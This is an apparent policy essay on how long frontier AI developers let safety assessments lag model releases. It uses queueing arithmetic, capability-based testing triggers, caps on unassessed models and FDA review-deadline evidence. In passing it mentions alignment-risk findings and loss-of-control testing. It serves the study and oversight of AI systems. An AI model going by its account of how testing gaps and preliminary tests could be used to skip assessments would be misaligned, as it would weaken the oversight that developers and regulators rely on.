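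The formula also needs a value for B, which developers have not supplied. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety policies against 65 criteria adapted largely from older high-risk industries. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The study scored written policies rather than practice, so a company may have a clearer standard internally, but outsiders cannot hold it to a number it has not published.

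A regulator can avoid part of this problem by directly limiting the average number of unassessed models. Dividing both sides of the formula by T gives L/T ≤ B/(365 × h), so a yearly risk budget already amounts to such a limit. The regulator could choose the limit by judgement, as engineers originally did with reactor repair times. With a limit of one-quarter, a developer that releases a model every 84 days has 21 days for each assessment. At OpenAI's average gap of 52.5 days, it would have about 13 days, and at Anthropic's average of 26 days, it would have 6.5.

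One-quarter is only an example, and a regulator would have to defend whatever figure it chose. But anyone with a list of release and completion dates could check whether a company was complying.

Interim safeguards can justify a longer delay because they reduce h. The most extreme safeguard is to withdraw the model. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after releasing them, because of a US export-control directive, and began restoring Fable 5 on 1 July. If part of Fable 5's assessment had been unfinished, the delay would have added almost no public risk during the 19-day suspension, although staff could still have used the model. The suspension also cut off every customer, so blocking only the untested subject would usually be better.

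### Why the delay grows

Suppose one team assesses every model, and the developer releases each model when it joins the queue for assessment. An assessment takes 20 days on average. If the team is still assessing an earlier model, the new model's assessment has to wait.

The simplest mathematical version, known as the M/M/1 queue, has four main assumptions. Releases arrive at random, at a steady average rate. The length of each assessment varies widely around its average, following what statisticians call an exponential distribution. The team takes models in order of arrival. It doesn't work faster when the queue gets longer. If S is the average length of an assessment, the mean time from release to completion is:

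L = S × T ÷ (T − S), as long as T is greater than S

| Days between releases | Mean days to completion | Average number of unassessed models | Days permitted by a one-quarter limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 0.5 | 15 |
| 30 | 60 | 2 | 7.5 |
| 25 | 100 | 4 | 6.25 |
| 20 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit | 5 |

When releases go from every 60 days to every 30, the permitted delay halves but the actual delay doubles. With a release every 25 days on average, the team is busy only 80% of the time, but the average model still waits 80 days before its assessment starts, because the team cannot use quiet weeks to get ahead on a month with three releases. With a release every 20 days, the team has no spare time to catch up after an unusually long assessment, so the backlog keeps growing.

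These assumptions make the delay longer than it would be for a developer that plans its launches. If releases were still random but every assessment took exactly 20 days, the mean delay at T = 25 would be 60 days instead of 100. If the releases were also evenly spaced, no release would wait for its assessment to start, and the delay would be 20 days.

Anthropic's actual dates fall between these cases. One team that took exactly 20 days to assess each of the nine models would have finished an average of 24 days after release, well below the 87 days the formula gives for an average gap of 26 days between releases. If each assessment had taken 28 days, in line with the example in the EU's Code, the average would have been 44 days and the delays would have tended to lengthen. The assessment of Opus 5, released on 24 July, would not have been finished until 22 September.

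Eight more days of work therefore add 20 days to the average delay. If each release needed 28 days of work and releases came 26 days apart, the team would fall further behind for as long as that pace lasted, however carefully the company planned its launches.

This problem is worse for outside evaluators because several developers want their time. Together, Anthropic and OpenAI released 14 models between 5 February and 3 September, or one every 16 days on average. An outside team that spent 20 days on each would never have caught up. The releases also cluster. Both companies released a model on 5 February, and Fable 5.1 and Astra came out two days apart in September. An evaluator with enough staff for an average month could still have too few in the week when companies most want results.

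### Starting earlier and adding testers

The simplest remedy is to start the assessment before release. If an assessment takes 28 days and the rule allows it to finish up to seven days after release, testers need the model at least 21 days before release. Testers still get the full 28 days, and the public spends less time using an unassessed model.

This works only if the developer stops changing the model or repeats the tests that a change affects. In its 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute recorded that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had run their final biology tests on the same version of the model they released. It did not record this for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro or Meta's Llama 4. A developer that gives testers an early version should have to list what it changed afterwards.

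Starting assessments earlier takes the same 21 days off every model's delay, but if there are too few testers to keep up with new models, the growing backlog will eventually add more delay than the earlier start removes.

Adding testers does fix the delay, and a second team helps more than one might expect. In the random queue with a release every 25 days, two teams sharing the work would cut the mean delay from 100 days to about 24. Most of the improvement comes from having somebody free when two releases arrive close together. Each team would be free 60% of the time. A company under pressure to save money would probably see this as waste, although the testers could use the time to improve their methods or repeat important tests.

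A second team can't reduce the delay below the 20 days an assessment takes. Two teams would also fail to keep up if releases arrived every 10 days, about Anthropic's pace in September. Developers that share outside evaluators could agree to space out their releases, but they would have to be careful about competition law, and each would want the earliest date.

### Assessing only what changed

A developer can also reduce the work for each model by comparing it with one it has already assessed, as Anthropic did for several of its 2026 releases. In May, it concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance the capability frontier beyond Anthropic's most capable model. It said much the same about Sonnet 5 in June, and in July it judged that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5.

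In the example with 28-day assessments, if these comparisons let the team assess each of these three models in five days, the average delay across all nine models would fall from 44 days to about 26. The assessment of Fable 5, the most capable model released that summer, would no longer have to wait for the assessment of Opus 4.8 to finish, so Fable 5's delay would fall from 49 days to 28.

Anthropic was right to still run a range of tests on all three models, because a weaker model may behave worse than a stronger one. For instance, a test of abilities alone would not have revealed that Sonnet 5's alignment risk, though "very low", was higher than that of earlier Sonnet models.

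A model's place in a company's range also doesn't reliably show which abilities it has. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for everyday work and sells Fable as its more capable line. Yet Opus 5.5 without its safeguards scored 67.6% on the cybersecurity test mentioned above, while Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%. A developer that gave Opus 5.5 a lighter cyber assessment because of its name would have skipped tests that the model needed. The quick comparison has to cover each dangerous ability separately, because a model can be weaker overall but better at one of them.

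Developers also change products without changing the underlying model. On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card to cover "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra. An appendix seems sensible because many of Astra's test results should still apply. But an agent that runs all day has more opportunities to do damage than a model that runs only when prompted, so the new tests should focus on long periods of unsupervised work and on what the agent can access.

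### Waiting for a gain in capability

A more systematic approach is to require a full assessment only when a model's abilities have grown by a specified amount. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in May 2025 and which the company has since replaced, had a rule of this kind. Testers first ran a preliminary assessment to find out whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one that had been through the full process. Either of two things would trigger a new full assessment:

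- The model's results on automated tests in risky fields had improved by the equivalent of at least four times more effective compute, a measure that combines raw computing power with better training methods.
- Six months' worth of improvements had accumulated in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities.

The company's Responsible Scaling Officer could also order a full assessment. Otherwise the policy required no further testing.

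This type of trigger makes the testers' workload depend on progress rather than on how many products a company releases. If a developer divides one large improvement among four releases, it still needs only about one full assessment. The rule also catches a series of small improvements that comparing each model only with its immediate predecessor could miss. Suppose each release improves on the last by the equivalent of a 1.6-fold increase in effective compute. The total increase is about 2.6-fold after two releases and 4.1-fold after three, so the third release triggers a full assessment even though no single step was large.

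At Anthropic's 2026 pace, a trigger for full assessments could make the queue manageable. If only the four Mythos models from April to November had needed one, a new model would have reached the queue every 72 days on average. One team taking 28 days per assessment could have finished each without making any model wait. If an assessment could lag release by at most one-quarter of that 72-day interval, or 18 days, the team would have needed to start at least 10 days before release.

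The details of the 2025 rule now look too loose. Anthropic measured the second trigger in calendar time because it had no better way to estimate the effect of these improvements. But six months is long enough to release seven models, as Anthropic did between early February and the end of June. A model just below the fourfold threshold also needed no further testing, even if it had improved sharply at one dangerous task. A better version would have separate triggers for biology, cyberattacks and loss of control, and a maximum interval of perhaps three months.

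Triggers also depend on the preliminary tests detecting a change. If the tests underestimate a model, the company will skip the full assessment that might have revealed the mistake. The company would have a reason to prefer tests that rarely trigger more work, so an outside evaluator should approve the tests and occasionally run a full assessment on a model that did not meet the trigger.

When a model triggers a full assessment, that assessment should lag release the least, because the model's abilities are furthest from anything the developer has tested. A sensible trigger rule would require most of the assessment before release and allow short delays mainly for other models.

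### Limits on unassessed and overdue models

A regulator could instead limit how many unassessed models a developer may have in use at once. With a limit of one, the developer would have to finish assessing each model before releasing the next.

If Anthropic had followed this rule with one team and 20-day assessments, it would have had to delay five of its nine releases by 3 to 11 days. With 28-day assessments, it would have had to delay seven by 5 to 32 days. These delays would be noticeable in a competitive market but not long, and the company could have avoided most of them by starting earlier or hiring a second team.

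The cap prevents a backlog, but a developer could still have one unassessed model at all times by releasing each new model as soon as it finishes assessing the last. The cap therefore needs a limit on L/T as well. Regulators would also have to watch for developers that bundle several models into one release.

A milder rule would prohibit a new release only while an earlier assessment was overdue. With a 21-day deadline and 20-day assessments, Anthropic would have had to delay only Opus 5, by three days. A developer could still release a large model and a cheaper version in the same month if both assessments were on schedule.

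The rule's main advantage is that the people who sell the models would want the testers to have enough staff and computing power, because the next launch would depend on finishing the previous assessment. But they might also press the testers to finish carelessly.

The rule should have two exceptions. A company should be able to release an update that only repairs a security flaw or strengthens a safeguard, even if another assessment is late. It should also be able to proceed with a release if the assessment is late because an outside evaluator had the model for the agreed time and did not finish. The interim safeguards on the earlier model would then stay in place. Without this exception, one understaffed evaluator could delay releases at several companies.

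None of these limits applies to a model that only the developer's staff use. OpenAI's controls for Astra suggest how to cover such a model. The company introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before internal use, followed by a period of restricted use before staff can use it widely as a coding agent. A developer may produce many internal versions between two releases, so fully assessing each one would overwhelm the testers. For most internal versions, a short test that can block wider use is a more realistic requirement.

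### Whether deadlines make testing worse

A deadline may make testers less thorough, particularly if the company's next launch depends on their work. The best-known evidence on this comes from drug reviews. In 1992, the FDA agreed to review drugs faster in return for fees from drug companies. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. By 2008, the FDA was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within 10 months, or six months for priority drugs.

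Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that drugs approved shortly before the deadline were more likely to prove unsafe. The FDA found mistakes in their data, and Carpenter published corrected figures that summer. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 later had a severe safety problem, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs. A problem counted as severe if the drug left the market or received the FDA's strongest warning. The original figures were 14% and 3%.

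These percentages represent only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five warnings, which is a lot in a sample this small, but said the FDA's own records had missed many too. Even the corrected figures can't prove that haste caused the problems. Drugs with doubtful safety may take longer to review, so more of them would be approved near the deadline anyway.

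The FDA said it could not reproduce the original results. Douglas Throckmorton, a senior official at its drug centre, said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline (Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*). In Carpenter's corrected figures, 28% of the drugs were in the near-deadline group, so the two sides may have defined "near the deadline" differently.

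Carpenter and other colleagues published a further study in 2012. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that it contained clear errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected for both, the link between time limits and later safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli had defended the FDA's position in 2008 as one of its economists, so both sides had some stake in the dispute.

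The drug evidence is therefore too weak to settle whether deadlines make products unsafe. It also comes from reviews that last months, whereas an AI tester with three days, as Apollo Research had with Astra, is under much greater pressure. The gaps in Anthropic's early quarterly tests also suggest that short deadlines can hurt quality.

Corrections to system cards offer a little more evidence. Anthropic changed a test score for Opus 4.6 from 70.7% to 70.6% five days after release, and corrected the description of a test limit for Opus 4.8 six days after release. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a set of health questions after 19 days because it had set up the test wrong. The first two errors were trivial, and the third did not concern severe risks. Companies that publish a long report on release day will make some mistakes, and correcting them openly is better than delaying the whole report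 until it is perfect.

The consequences of missing a deadline probably matter more than its length. If a missed deadline embarrasses the testers or cancels a launch, they have a strong reason to call the work finished. If it only keeps the interim safeguards on longer, the testers can ask for another week without causing a crisis. The FDA moved in this direction in 2008, when it relaxed its rules on meeting review deadlines.

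An AI rule should do the same, but it should not let the developer release another model during the extension. The developer should also have to publish the list of required tests before the assessment period starts and explain why it later drops any of them. A regulator could then repeat a sample of tests from assessments finished in the last few days before a deadline and compare the errors with those in assessments finished earlier. That would provide direct evidence about AI within a year or two.
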